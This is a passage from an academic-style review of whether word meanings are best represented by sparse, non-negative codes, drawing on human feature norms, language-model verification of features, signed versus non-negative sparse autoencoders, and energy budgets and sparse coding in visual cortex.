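In the first two rows, the last three columns cover only the 415 concepts that both sets contain, and leave out category names such as "is a bird". The ranges for distinct features are estimated from Devereux and colleagues' counts, assuming that all the counts refer to those 415 concepts. In the McRae norms, 446 features apply to three or more concepts. The average concept also has 4.1 features that apply to only one or two concepts, which makes about 1,700 entries across the 415 concepts. These represent about 1,700 distinct features if each feature applies to one concept, or 850 if each applies to two. The range in the second row is calculated the same way from the CSLB norms, which have 598 widely shared features and 3.4 rarer ones per concept.

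All three tables are very sparse, with a smaller share of active entries than the largest NNSE model, where about 5.1% are active. The number of features per word is less consistent. Vinson and Vigliocco report averages for 22 semantic fields, such as animals, tools and verbs of motion. These averages run from 22.0 to 34.2, all above the range of 10 to 20 that Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell cite these norms to support. Much of the difference probably comes from the cut-off. If one student writes "has a tail" for some animal, the entry stays in Vinson and Vigliocco's table because plenty of others wrote it for other animals, whereas the McRae rule would remove it.

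### The storage argument

According to the economy-of-storage argument, describing a full vocabulary takes many features because features such as wheels and antennae apply to so few words, so recording every feature a word lacks would be wasteful.

Vinson and Vigliocco's norms contain 1,029 features, so recording a yes or no for each takes 1,029 bits per word. A label for one feature takes 11 bits. For a word with 30 features, listing only those features takes 330 bits, about a third as much. The advantage shrinks as the list grows and disappears at about 94 features.

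This reasoning works best for objects. According to Vinson and Vigliocco, words for events have more features that apply across many semantic fields, such as being intentional or involving motion. The argument also assumes that people store each fact separately with each concept. They could instead store "has a head" once, for animals in general, and infer it for turtles when needed. This would be even more economical, but each concept would then be stored with far fewer features than a person knows to be true of it.

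### What people leave out of a list

A list contains what someone thinks of and decides to write down in a short time. Devereux and colleagues designed sessions of about an hour with 30 concepts each, which allows about two minutes per concept. The students in Vinson and Vigliocco's study generally described 30 to 40 words in about 45 minutes.

The instructions also affect which features participants list. Vinson and Vigliocco asked for features that would "uniquely identify that word even among similar words". A participant who follows this instruction for "dog" will leave out many features that dogs share with every other mammal. Low overlap between concepts is one of the findings that Murphy and colleagues take from the norms, but Vinson and Vigliocco had partly asked participants for it.

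The cut-off then removes some of the obvious properties that people do mention. In a sample of the answers that Devereux and colleagues collected for "turtle", 23 people mentioned a shell and two mentioned a small head. With a cut-off of five, the norms would not include a head for turtles, although every participant surely knew that turtles have one.

Editing can also increase the number of features. When someone lists "has a long neck", the researchers' rules add "has a neck" as a second feature. The number of features per concept therefore depends partly on how the researchers divide up the answers.

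Comparing the CSLB and McRae norms helps show how stable that number is. Across the 415 shared concepts, and with the same cut-off, the number of features in one set correlated only 0.35 with the number in the other, so one count accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other. The two sets agree better about which concepts are similar to each other (0.62), so the lists do contain information about meaning. But if the length of a list measured how many features people store for a concept, the counts from two such similar studies should have correlated more strongly.

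### Checking every feature

Researchers can avoid some of these omissions through feature verification, which means checking whether each listed feature is true of each concept, including those it wasn't listed for. This takes so many judgements that researchers have usually restricted it. *Semantic Feature Verification in FLAN-T5* (2023) draws on an earlier Dutch-language project, the Leuven norms, in which four raters checked features for 129 animals and 166 artefacts. The raters judged animal features only for animals and artefact features only for artefacts, so their answers can't show how often a feature listed for one domain is also true of things in the other.

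Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts*, used language models to check a much larger table. Fifty online workers first listed about 25,000 features for 786 concrete concepts. The researchers merged near-identical phrases, which left 20,000 features, and randomly sampled about 8,200 of them. This gave roughly 6.4 million concept-feature pairs.

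The feature "has a long neck" shows what verification adds. Most people list it for giraffes and swans but for few other things. When researchers ask directly, most people agree that it is also true of a duck, a beer bottle and a cello.

To test whether a model could replace human judges, Suresh and colleagues had 556 workers judge 10,545 pairs, with at least five judgements on each. The workers disagreed on about 40% of the pairs. The researchers tested the models on the 6,122 pairs where everyone agreed, then chose a two-step procedure. Google's open model Flan-T5 judged every pair that the workers had not listed, and OpenAI's GPT-4o rechecked the pairs Flan-T5 accepted. A feature counted as true only if both models accepted it.

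| | Features listed by people | After checking by language models |
|---|---|---|
| Features per concept | about 20 | about 700 |
| Cells filled | 0.24% | 8.5% |
| Features true of only one concept | 78% | 5% |

By these figures, the checked table is about 35 times as dense as the listed one. The figure of 700 needs some caution, though. Flan-T5 alone accepted 534,010 pairs, or 679 per concept, which already makes about 700 with the 20 that people had listed. Either GPT-4o rejected almost nothing, or the figure describes the table before the recheck. *Human-machine cooperation for semantic feature listing* (2023) also warns that feature lists generated by language models are prone to significant error.

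Even a small error rate has a large effect when most pairs are false. Suresh and colleagues report that their method separates true from false pairs with a $d'$ above 3, where $d'$ is a signal detection measure of how well a judge tells two kinds of case apart. An unbiased judge with a $d'$ of exactly 3 would accept about 93% of the true pairs and 7% of the false ones. If such a judge accepted 700 of 8,200 features for a concept, only about 175 of the 8,200 would be true of it, and more than 500 of the acceptances would be errors. This is only an illustration, because the actual balance between the two kinds of error may be quite different. Still, 175 is nearly nine times the number that people listed.

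The human judges were also told to accept properties that are only sometimes true, such as "brown" for a dog. A stricter rule would have produced a sparser table.

The additional features seem to reflect something about meaning. Suresh and colleagues constructed 1,424 questions asking which of two concepts was more similar to a third, choosing cases where the two tables implied opposite answers. For example, "accordion" is closer to "flute" than to "geyser" in the checked table, but closer to "geyser" in the listed table. The majority of 31 students agreed with the checked table on 86% of the questions. However, the listed table was a weak baseline. Fifty workers who saw up to 75 words each could have produced at most 3,750 lists, or fewer than five per concept, compared with 30 in the McRae norms. Suresh and colleagues had also merged few features, so "is hairy" and "is furry" remained separate.

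They conclude that people's knowledge of features may be considerably richer than earlier norms suggested. This is a serious problem for the figure of 10 to 20, but it does not show that people store hundreds of features with each concept. Few people can have learned as a separate fact that a cello has a long neck. When asked, people may picture a cello and work out the answer. Listing probably underestimates what people store, while verification also counts what they can infer.

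The greater density also weakens the storage argument. Identifying one of 8,200 features takes about 13 bits, so listing 700 of them takes about 9,100 bits, more than the 8,200 needed to record a yes or no for every feature. Sparsity still allows a saving, because a more efficient code could store the same row in about 3,500 bits.

### Rating every word on the same attributes

Both methods begin with properties that people put into words. Binder, Conant and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a brain-based componential semantic representation*, object that such properties are themselves complex concepts. People have to learn what a feather or a wing is, just as they learn what a bird is. They also find it implausible that the brain has a dedicated system for every possible feature. They propose describing all words with one set of 65 attributes that correspond to known kinds of brain processing.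 The attributes cover the senses, movement, space, time, causes, social life and emotion, and include having a characteristic colour, making a loud sound and making you feel afraid.

Binder and colleagues collected ratings for 434 nouns, 62 verbs and 39 adjectives from 1,743 online participants. In each session, a participant rated how far each attribute applied to one word, from 0 to 6. After the researchers removed careless responses, each word had an average of about 29 sets of ratings. Unlike a list with a dozen entries, these ratings can give a word a nonzero value on every attribute.

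This proposal directly challenges the coverage premise because it uses the same small set of attributes for buses, beetles and everything else. Even if the 65 attributes could only be on or off, they would allow $2^{65}$ patterns, or about 37 quintillion, so capacity is not an obstacle. But the attributes may not be able to replace the facts in the norms. None of them is about wheels, so a person who knows that buses have wheels must store this some other way, perhaps as a link between the concepts "bus" and "wheel". There could be a very large number of such links. A small set of attributes may therefore be enough to describe how people experience things, even if their factual knowledge needs many more features.

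### Abstract words

The McRae and CSLB norms leave out abstract words. Vinson and Vigliocco's norms partly fill this gap with event words, which range from simple actions, such as kicking, to more abstract ones, such as suggesting and losing. Words for exchanges average 23.5 features and words for communication 28.9, compared with 27 to 32 for different kinds of object. This suggests that people can list about as many features for fairly abstract events as for objects. However, they agree less about the features of events. In a comparison of equally familiar words, mentions of all features totalled 97 for events and 122 for animals.

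Properties are harder to list for concepts such as "fate", "theory" and "mercy", which have no parts or colours. Much of what people know about them concerns their relations to other ideas. Binder and colleagues included all three among 99 abstract nouns, which participants could rate on attributes for emotion, social life and mental activity.

Binder and his co-authors also describe earlier work by Crutch and colleagues, who had people rate 200 abstract and 200 concrete nouns on qualities such as time, emotion, morality and social interaction. The ratings predicted how well a patient with severe aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, understood abstract nouns when the wrong answers were more or less similar in meaning to the right one, but a measure of similarity computed from text did not. A later analysis found that three underlying factors accounted for 81% of the variation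 in the ratings. So a few general dimensions capture much of how people rate abstract words, though this doesn't show how much of the words' meaning the ratings capture. The vocabulary that Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell modelled also includes words like "of" and "the", and it is hard to imagine what a participant could list or rate for them.

### Could the ratings still be sparse?

A defender of the economy premise can reply that a nonzero rating does not mean an active feature, and that the ratings that matter may be concentrated in a few attributes. The rating procedure partly supports this reply. Binder and colleagues warned participants that some questions would be almost nonsensical for their word, such as whether a shoe is an event with a predictable duration. Participants could answer "not applicable", which the researchers converted to 0. Averaging hides many of these zeros. If 28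 people give a 0 and one gives a 1, the average is 0.03, which counts as active if any nonzero value does.

Suppose a word has an average rating of 5 on six attributes and 0.2 on the other 59. A plain count would treat all 65 attributes as active. But the graded measure $S$ introduced earlier gives 0.84, which is slightly sparser than the row for "cherry" in the invented sparse code, where only two of six dimensions were active.

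Whether real words look like this depends partly on how finely the attributes divide experience. Binder and colleagues found that ratings for vision, colour, pattern, shape, texture, weight and touch were related, so a word for a physical object may score high on most of them and have far more than six strong attributes. Merging related attributes would reduce the number again. In a factor analysis of the nouns and verbs, 16 factors accounted for 81% of the variation, but the researchers kept all 65 attributes for their later analyses because the remaining 19% might reflect real complexity in what people know.

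If the reply succeeds, it supports only the economy premise. A word with six strong attributes out of 65 has a sparse description, but the attributes come from the kind of compact, all-purpose set that Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell thought could not describe a whole vocabulary.

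## Only positive features: the case for and against non-negativity

Feature norms and Binder and colleagues' ratings can't contain negative numbers, because feature norms count the people who list a property and the rating scale started at 0. The absence of negative numbers is therefore weak evidence about human concepts, and the positivity premise needs other support. There are three arguments for it: negative facts are too numerous to store, complex things are built up by adding parts, and neurons can't fire at a negative rate.

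### Negative facts have no end

Murphy and colleagues argue that it is uneconomical to describe things by the features they lack, such as that dogs do not have wheels. Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) make the same argument about cities in *SPINE*, their paper on turning dense word embeddings into sparse ones. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its erratic weather and large bridges, but it would be pointless to add that it lacks the Statue of Liberty, because the list of things it lacks is endless.

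This is a good reason for sparsity, which leaves most entries in a code at zero. It is a much weaker reason to ban negative numbers, because a sparse code that allows them can also give dogs a zero on the "wheels" dimension. Banning them saves only the sign of each active entry, or 51 bits out of about 2,100 for the average word in the largest NNSE model.

Leaving out negative facts also forces people or programs to treat a missing entry as a "no". Database designers call this the closed-world assumption, and it goes wrong when an entry is missing only because nobody knew the answer. For example, a zero in Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell's table of word statistics could mean that a word and a feature occurred together less often than chance, never, or too rarely to pass a frequency cut-off.

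People do remember some negative facts, mainly ones that break an expectation, such as that penguins can't fly. Simply not storing "flies" with penguins would not be enough, because people would infer that penguins fly from knowing that they are birds. Suppose someone knows 40 kinds of bird, three of them flightless. Storing "flies" separately with each flying bird takes 37 entries, while storing it once for birds in general and noting three exceptions takes four. The smallest memory would therefore contain a few negative facts.

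Feature norms record exceptions as ordinary features. In the McRae norms, for example, "cannot fly" is a feature of penguins, with a positive value like any other. A non-negative code can also represent negative facts, but each one needs its own dimension, such as "flightless". The number of extra dimensions stays manageable as long as people store only the surprising negative facts.

### Parts that add up

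The argument from parts comes from Lee and Seung (1999), in *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization*. Like NNSE, their method approximates a table of data $V$ by the product of two smaller tables,

$$V \approx WH, \qquad W \ge 0, \qquad H \ge 0.$$

When the data are pictures of faces, each column of $W$ is a small picture used as a building block, and $H$ gives the amount of each block in each face. Lee and Seung found that many blocks looked like parts of a face, such as a nose or a mouth. Principal component analysis, a close relative of SVD that allows negative numbers, gave blocks that looked like whole, distorted faces. This method can start with a whole face and subtract the areas that don't fit. Non-negative matrix factorisation can't subtract, so a block is only useful if everything in it belongs in the picture. Lee and Seung also applied non-negative factorisation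 to encyclopedia articles, where the blocks were groups of related words.

This reasoning holds only if both tables are non-negative. NNSE and sparse autoencoders constrain only the codes, so a dictionary entry can still subtract. In an invented example with two input values, one for feathers and one for flying, a sparrow is (1, 1) and a penguin is (1, 0).

| | Dictionary without negative numbers | Dictionary with negative numbers |
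|---|---|---|
| Entries | feathered (1, 0); flying (0, 1) | bird (1, 1); flightless (0, −1) |
| Sparrow | feathered + flying | bird |
| Penguin | feathered | bird + flightless |

Both dictionaries reproduce the input exactly, and both use only non-negative codes. But in the dictionary on the right, "flightless" cancels part of "bird", which Lee and Seung's method prevents. That dictionary is also sparser. To encode 37 flying birds and three flightless ones, it needs 43 active entries, while the dictionary without negative numbers needs 77.

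Some methods constrain both tables to be non-negative. According to Subramanian and colleagues, an earlier method called Sparse Overcomplete Word Vectors does this for word embeddings. Such methods can't reproduce negative numbers in their input.

Constraining only the codes still confines a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions to a cone, as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) points out. The cone is the set of points that can be reached by adding non-negative amounts of the dictionary directions. If the dictionary contains both a direction and its opposite, the cone includes the whole line through them. A non-negative code can therefore express anything a signed code can, but it may need up to twice as many dimensions.

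### Firing rates

Lee and Seung also appealed to the fact that a neuron's firing rate can't be negative. But many neurons fire steadily at rest and can send a signal by slowing down. Dopamine neurons, for example, fire a few times a second at rest. They speed up after an unexpected reward and pause when an expected one fails to arrive. Measured from the resting rate, this signal can be positive or negative, although its negative range is smaller, because a neuron that fires five times a second at rest can slow down by only five but speed up by much more.

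The nervous system represents some signed quantities with two non-negative signals, one for each direction. The retina does this for contrast. Its ON cells respond when a spot becomes brighter than its surroundings, and its OFF cells respond when the spot becomes darker.

Inhibitory neurons also fire at positive rates, but they reduce the activity of the cells they connect to. They are like a latent with negative numbers in its dictionary entry, which subtracts when its activation is positive. In this respect the brain is more like NNSE or a sparse autoencoder than like Lee and Seung's method, which allows no subtraction.

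A single neuron can't have a negative firing rate. But if the brain represents a feature by a pattern over many neurons, the feature can have a negative value, for example when one group fires less than another. The biological evidence therefore makes non-negative codes plausible for individual cells, but it doesn't establish whether the features that make up word meanings can take negative values.

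### One scale or two: hot and cold

Many meanings seem to lie between two opposites. In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues developed the semantic differential, a questionnaire on which people rate words on seven-point scales with opposites at the ends, such as good and bad, strong and weak, or active and passive. They found that three dimensions (evaluation, potency and activity) accounted for much of the variation in the ratings. A single signed number would be a natural way to represent each dimension.

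However, Binder and colleagues built the opposites into their questionnaire by asking separately how bright and how dark something is, and likewise for large and small and for pleasant and unpleasant. People could answer these questions whether they store one scale with two ends or two scales with one end each, so the ratings can't settle which they store.

The invented table below shows temperature in both forms.

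| Word | One signed dimension | "Hot" | "Cold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| oven | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| ice | −0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| desert | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| theorem | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a thing with a single temperature $t$, the conversion is simple:

$$\text{hot} = \max(0, t), \qquad \text{cold} = \max(0, -t), \qquad t = \text{hot} - \text{cold}.$$

The split doubles the number of dimensions, but it does not make the code for any one word longer. In a signed code with 1,000 dimensions, each active entry needs a 10-bit label for its position and one more bit for its sign. In a non-negative code with 2,000 dimensions, each active entry needs an 11-bit label and no sign bit. The drawback is that the dictionary has twice as many entries to learn.

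The split also loses the link between opposites. "Oven" and "ice" now have no active dimension in common, so this part of the code makes them as unrelated as "oven" and "theorem". The signed code does link them, but it places "oven" further from "ice" than from "theorem", even though hot and cold things have temperature in common. A non-negative code can restore the link with a third dimension for having a noticeable temperature. If "oven" and "ice" both have 0.9 there, the cosine between their codes rises from 0 to 0.5, but each word then needs one more active dimension.

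In return, the split code can represent more. A desert is hot by day and cold at night, and the split code can record both, while the signed dimension averages them into something slightly warm. A zero on the signed dimension is also ambiguous, because it could mean that something is lukewarm or that it has no temperature. In the split code, lukewarm tea could have small positive values on both "hot" and "cold", which leaves zeros on both for things with no temperature. Each dimension also has only one end, so readers need only one list of top words and one label to understand it.

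### Sparse autoencoders with signed latents

Most sparse autoencoders use the split form, because their latents can't be negative. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that this breaks up concepts that naturally have two directions, such as male and female, or loses one of the directions. They show that three common designs each amount to one step of a standard algorithm for finding sparse codes, with the codes constrained to be non-negative. One of these designs, TopK, keeps the $k$ largest latent values for each token and sets the rest to zero. Removing the constraint from TopK gives AbsTopK, which keeps the $k$ values furthest from zero, positive or negative. In one of their AbsTopK models, a single latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

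Zhu and his co-authors trained both designs, and a third called JumpReLU, on four language models with up to four billion parameters. AbsTopK reconstructed the activations more accurately in most settings. They also report that it did best on every probing and steering task, but in their detailed results, which cover six tasks and eight model layers, it scored highest in 40 of 48 comparisons, tied for first in one and lost seven. Its lead was most consistent on two tasks that involve deleting latents. One tests whether deletion removes a misleading association from a classifier, and the other tests whether deleting the latents for one concept leaves other concepts intact.

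They did not run the benchmark's automated test of how readable the latents are, because other researchers had questioned its reliability. Their direct evidence that signed latents are easier to interpret is therefore mainly examples such as "man" and "woman".

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) compared TopK and AbsTopK again, with the same training procedure for both. The table gives the reconstruction error (lower is better).

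| Data | TopK | AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, features in random directions | 0.447 | 0.318 |
| Artificial, features in clustered directions | 0.357 | 0.303 |
| Activations of Pythia-160M, a language model | 0.166 | 0.177 |
| Activations of DINOv2, a vision model | 0.217 | 0.235 |

Nelson and colleagues generated the artificial data from features whose amounts were as often negative as positive, so a signed code had a clear advantage. On real activations, AbsTopK was 7% to 8% worse. We would expect this if most features in real networks had only one end, but it is not strong evidence for that, because training could also have affected the comparison. Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training may explain why their results disagree with those of Zhu and colleagues.

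TopK also did better at removing misleading associations from a classifier, scoring 0.381 against 0.330. Nelson and colleagues warn that this test may favour TopK, because the test deletes a concept by setting latents to zero, and zero clearly means "absent" only in a non-negative code.

AbsTopK was clearly more stable than TopK when trained on Pythia-160M several times from different random starting points. The matched dictionary entries of two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with AbsTopK and 0.81 with TopK. The sets of active latents for the same token overlapped by 63% with AbsTopK and 40% with TopK.

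### Half as many latents

Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, tested directly whether signed latents save space. If a share $p$ of all features come in exact opposite pairs, a non-negative dictionary with $H$ latents could shrink to

$$H_{\pm} = H\left(1 - \frac{p}{2}\right).$$

If every feature had an opposite, half the latents would be enough. If one in ten did, the saving would be 5%.

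Wieciech and colleagues modified the gated SAE, which calculates separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. They compared a signed version with 16,384 latents to the usual non-negative version with 32,768, at three sites in each of two language models. With an average of 64 active latents per token, the signed version captured almost the same share of the variation in the activations, ranging from 0.8 percentage points less to 2.2 points more.

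The twofold difference in dictionary size is misleading because many latents in the larger dictionary were dead, or practically never active. At one site in Pythia-1B, where the signed version did better, about 74% of the non-negative latents were dead, leaving roughly 8,600 working latents, while nearly all 16,384 signed ones worked. The signed SAE therefore had almost twice as many working latents at this site, so its success doesn't show that it needed fewer. When both versions had 16,384 latents, the signed one was better at two of the six sites, about equal at one and slightly worse at three.

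Other design choices also mattered. At the same site in Pythia-1B, with 32,768 latents each, the signed gated SAE captured 74% of the variation, the non-negative gated SAE 71%, and AbsTopK only 67%. AbsTopK also used a different type of encoder, so comparing it with the gated SAEs does not isolate the effect of the sign.

### Are the two sides opposites?

The example of "man" and "woman" suggests that the two sides of a signed latent should mean opposite things. Wieciech and colleagues checked this with 150 latents that were active in both directions. They collected 12 passages for each side of a latent and gave them to two language models without identifying the method used. The models described each side and then judged how the two were related.

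Among the 135 latents on which the judges agreed, only two (1.5%) had sides with opposite meanings. One of them contrasted concrete, countable nouns with abstract plural ones. The sides were unrelated in 64% of cases, almost the same as the 65% for sides paired at random from different latents. AbsTopK did no better, with 59% unrelated. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), which studies a different kind of autoencoder, gives an example of unrelated sides, with "world", "global" and "international" on one side and "believe", "think" and "feel" on the other.

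The judges' agreement was only moderate, and when both sets of passages came from the same side of a latent, they recognised a relation in just 75% of cases. Both judges found both sides at least partly interpretable for only 36% of the signed latents. But they correctly identified all four clear pairs of opposites included as a check, so they probably did not overlook many obvious ones.

Wieciech and his co-authors explain the result by what training rewards. An SAE saves space by putting two features on one latent if they rarely occur together and point in roughly opposite directions, whatever they mean. For two equally common features that never occur together, with a cosine of $c \le 0$ between their directions, the best shared direction loses an average share of

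$$\frac{1 + c}{2}$$

of their squared length. Exact opposites ($c = -1$) lose nothing, a cosine of −0.5 costs a quarter, and unrelated directions at right angles cost half. When latents are scarce, the saving can be worth this loss.

The same audit weakens the complaint that non-negative SAEs break up natural pairs of opposites. Wieciech and colleagues also examined 30 pairs of non-negative latents whose dictionary directions were nearly opposite, and the judges found 63% of these pairs unrelated in meaning. Opposite directions in a network's geometry evidently need not have opposite meanings, so the hot and cold example may not be typical of what SAEs find.

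Signed latents may still be useful for controlling a model. When Wieciech and colleagues pushed a signed latent up and then down, the changes in the model's next-word predictions were usually nearly opposite. The average score was 0.83, where 1 means exactly opposite effects. Random directions of the same strength scored between −0.35 and −0.49, because pushing either way harmed the predictions in similar ways. Pairs of nearly opposite non-negative latents also had negative scores, so they did not work like one signed latent.

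However, a latent whose positive and negative values have unrelated meanings takes two lists of examples and two labels to interpret, so a dictionary of 16,384 such latents can have as many meanings to label as a non-negative dictionary of 32,768.

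## How sparse the brain's own code is

Neuroscientists have a separate case for sparse codes, based on the energy that neurons use and on recordings of individual cells rather than on what people can list or rate. The units here are neurons, and a neuron is active when it fires well above its resting level.

### What the cortex can afford

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Each spike lets charged atoms flow across the membranes of the neuron and of the thousands of cells it contacts, and the cells use energy to pump them back. In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) added up this energy use for rodents. They predicted that brains would save energy by using distributed codes with at most 15% of neurons active at once.

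Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, made the same kind of estimate for people. Judging by its glucose consumption, the human cortex uses about $3.4 \times 10^{21}$ molecules of ATP, the fuel of cells, per minute. Most of this goes on general upkeep and on keeping resting neurons ready to fire, which leaves $3.9 \times 10^{20}$ for spikes. Pumping the atoms back after one spike takes $2.2 \times 10^{9}$ molecules, and the cortex has about 19 billion neurons. The affordable average rate is therefore

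$$\frac{3.9 \times 10^{20} / 60}{2.2 \times 10^{9} \times 1.9 \times 10^{10}} \approx 0.16 \text{ spikes per neuron per second.}$$

Lennie counts ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, or 50 per second, as a strong signal. The budget supports one neuron in 312, or 0.3%, firing at that rate if all the others are silent. When he chose a favourable value for every uncertain quantity, the average rate the budget could support rose to 0.94 spikes per second, enough for about one neuron in 53. For visual cortex responding to a rich, flickering scene, he estimates between one in 63 and one in 25.

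Spikes turned out to use less energy than these estimates assumed. The early budgets multiplied the minimum charge needed for a spike by four, a factor measured in squid. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, replaced it with 1.24, measured in mammalian cortex. This cut the estimated share of signalling energy used by the spikes themselves in rodent cortex from 47% to 21%. *Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates* makes a similar correction, which raises the firing rate that Attwell and Laughlin's budget allows from 4 to 6.8 spikes per second. Lennie's result changes less, because he attributes about half the energy a spike uses to its effects on the receiving cells. Applying the new factor to his figures gives roughly one strongly active neuron in 230.

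However, an energy budget limits the total number of spikes, not the number of neurons that share them. Lennie's budget would also be met if every neuron in the cortex fired once every six seconds. In the terms used for model codes, the budget acts like an L1 penalty on total activity and does not set L0. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* makes this point about visual cortex, and adds that communication between neurons takes so much energy that having a few neurons fire vigorously may still be better.

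The percentage also depends on the length of the time window. *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception* estimates that neurons across the brain average one spike per second, and concludes that activity is 99.9% sparse in any given millisecond. If those spikes fell at random and evenly across neurons, about 18% of neurons would fire at least once in 200 milliseconds, so the same activity would be only about 82% sparse over that window.

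### Bits per active neuron

Energy limits make it worthwhile to get as much information as possible from each spike. Suppose a neuron is either on or off, and is on for a share $p$ of the time. The most information it can carry at each moment is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A neuron that is active half the time carries 1 bit, and dividing by the share of neurons that are active gives 2 bits per active neuron. A neuron that is active 5% of the time carries only 0.29 bits, but about 5.7 bits per active neuron, because its rare activity is more surprising. To carry 1,000 bits, a brain could use 1,000 neurons with 500 active, or about 3,500 neurons with 175 active.

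The second option saves spikes but needs more neurons, and idle neurons also use energy. Let a neuron cost one unit of energy at rest and $r$ additional units when active. The energy per bit is then

$$\frac{1 + rp}{H(p)}, \qquad \text{which is lowest when } p = (1-p)^{1+r}.$$

According to Lennie, firing ten spikes in 200 milliseconds uses more than 100 times as much energy as resting for that time. The table uses $r = 100$ for this ratio.

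| Share of neurons active | Bits per neuron | Bits per active neuron | Energy per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.0 | 51 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 5.7 | 21 |
| 3% | 0.19 | 6.5 | 21 |
| 0.32% (one in 312) | 0.03 | 9.7 | 42 |

The most energy-efficient share of active neurons is about 3%, the figure Lennie also takes from an earlier analysis by Levy and Baxter. A much sparser code wastes energy on idle neurons. With one neuron in 312 active, representing a bit takes almost as much energy as it does with half of them active. Lennie's two figures can both hold if activity is concentrated in a few regions at a time. He calculates that if 3% of neurons fired strongly in each busy region, less than 10% of the cortex could be busy at once.

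The result depends heavily on $r$. If an active neuron uses only ten units more energy than a resting one, the best share is 16%, and if it uses one unit more, the best share is 38%. This helps explain why a simulation in *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks* puts the energy minimum at 30% to 40% of neurons active. For signalling, that study counts only the energy used to generate and transmit spikes, not the energy used by their effects on receiving cells. It also includes the upkeep of supporting cells in the fixed energy use. Both choices lower the estimated energy use of active neurons relative to resting ones. The formula also treats neurons as independent and noise-free, which real neurons are not.

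These energy limits apply to using a code, whereas Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell argued from the resources needed to store facts. A memory held in the connections between neurons needs no spikes until something activates it, so the limits give the brain no reason to forget negative facts, such as that dogs lack wheels.

A separate argument connects sparse activity to storage. *Competitive Learning to Generate Sparse Representations for Associative Memory* (Sacouto and Wichert, 2023) describes a simple memory that links pairs of patterns by switching on the connection between two neurons whenever both are active. As it stores more pairs, more connections are on, until recalling one pattern also activates neurons that belong to others. By the paper's formulas, a memory with 1,024 neurons on each side can store about 9,000 patterns of eight active neurons before recall adds one wrong neuron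 on average. With 50 active neurons per pattern the limit is about 860, and with 512 it is 15. These figures assume that every neuron is active in equally many patterns, which is not true of ordinary images coded pixel by pixel.

### Filters learned from natural scenes

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field asked whether a preference for sparse codes could explain what neurons in the visual cortex respond to. The primary visual cortex, V1, contains "simple cells". Each responds to light and dark in a small area of the visual field, responds most strongly to edges or bars at a particular angle, and is tuned to a particular range of coarse or fine detail.

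Olshausen and Field described a small patch of an image, $I$, as a weighted sum of learned building blocks $\phi_i$, with weights $a_i$. They minimised

$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

As in NNSE, the objective combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on spreading activity, here scaled by $\sigma$. With $S(x) = \log(1+x^2)$, the penalty is 0.69 for a single weight of 1 and 0.81 for two weights of 0.71, which have the same total squared size. They also tried $S(x) = |x|$, the L1 penalty, and got similar results.

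The researchers took ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest and filtered them to even out coarse and fine detail. They trained 192 building blocks on patches of 16 by 16 pixels, starting from random values, which settled after about 400,000 patches. Nearly all the building blocks had become small, tilted stripes of light and dark at different positions, angles and scales. When the researchers mapped each unit's response with single spots of light, the receptive fields (the pattern of light and dark that a cell responds to) had much the same form. These fields matched those of real simple cells well but not exactly. On average, they were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 in the cortex, and they responded to a somewhat narrower range of detail than cortical cells do.

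These filters emerge because natural scenes are full of edges. An edge crossing a patch lights up many pixels together, so a code with one unit per pixel needs many active units to describe it, while a single building block shaped like a piece of edge can describe most of it. Principal component analysis misses this structure because it uses only how pairs of pixels vary together. It gives practically the same components for images whose edges have been scrambled, as long as those pairwise correlations remain.

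The stripes therefore come from the images as much as from the penalty. When Olshausen and Field trained the same program on artificial images made of isolated pixels, it learned isolated pixels, and when they used images made of overlapping gratings, it learned gratings. A sparsity penalty can recover the parts that make up the data if only a few of those parts occur at a time. This is encouraging for NNSE, but it leaves open whether word meanings have such parts.

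The weights could also be negative, so the result supports sparsity but not non-negativity. The experiment did not show that the brain minimises anything like $E$, and Olshausen and Field mention other learning methods based on similar principles that might give comparable filters. They also left some responses unexplained, such as the preference of some simple cells for one direction of movement and the more complicated behaviour of later visual areas. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), studied codes with more building blocks than the input requires, as in V1.

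Recordings do find sparse activity in many brain areas. *Toward a Universal Cortical Algorithm* (Ferrier, 2014) lists examples from the auditory and touch areas of rats, the olfactory system of insects, and V1 in primates watching natural scenes. The V1 result depends on context, because the same cells become more densely active when the image covers only their own receptive fields.

### Does visual cortex become sparser with experience?

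Low activity alone doesn't show that the brain actively makes its code sparse, since there is no obvious value to compare it with. In *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, Berkes, White and Fiser (2009) instead looked for a change in sparseness with experience. If V1 learns a sparse code from what an animal sees, its responses should become sparser as the animal gains experience. This happened in Olshausen and Field's simulation, where training raised the kurtosis of the weights from 7 to 20. Kurtosis increases when most values are near zero and a few are large.

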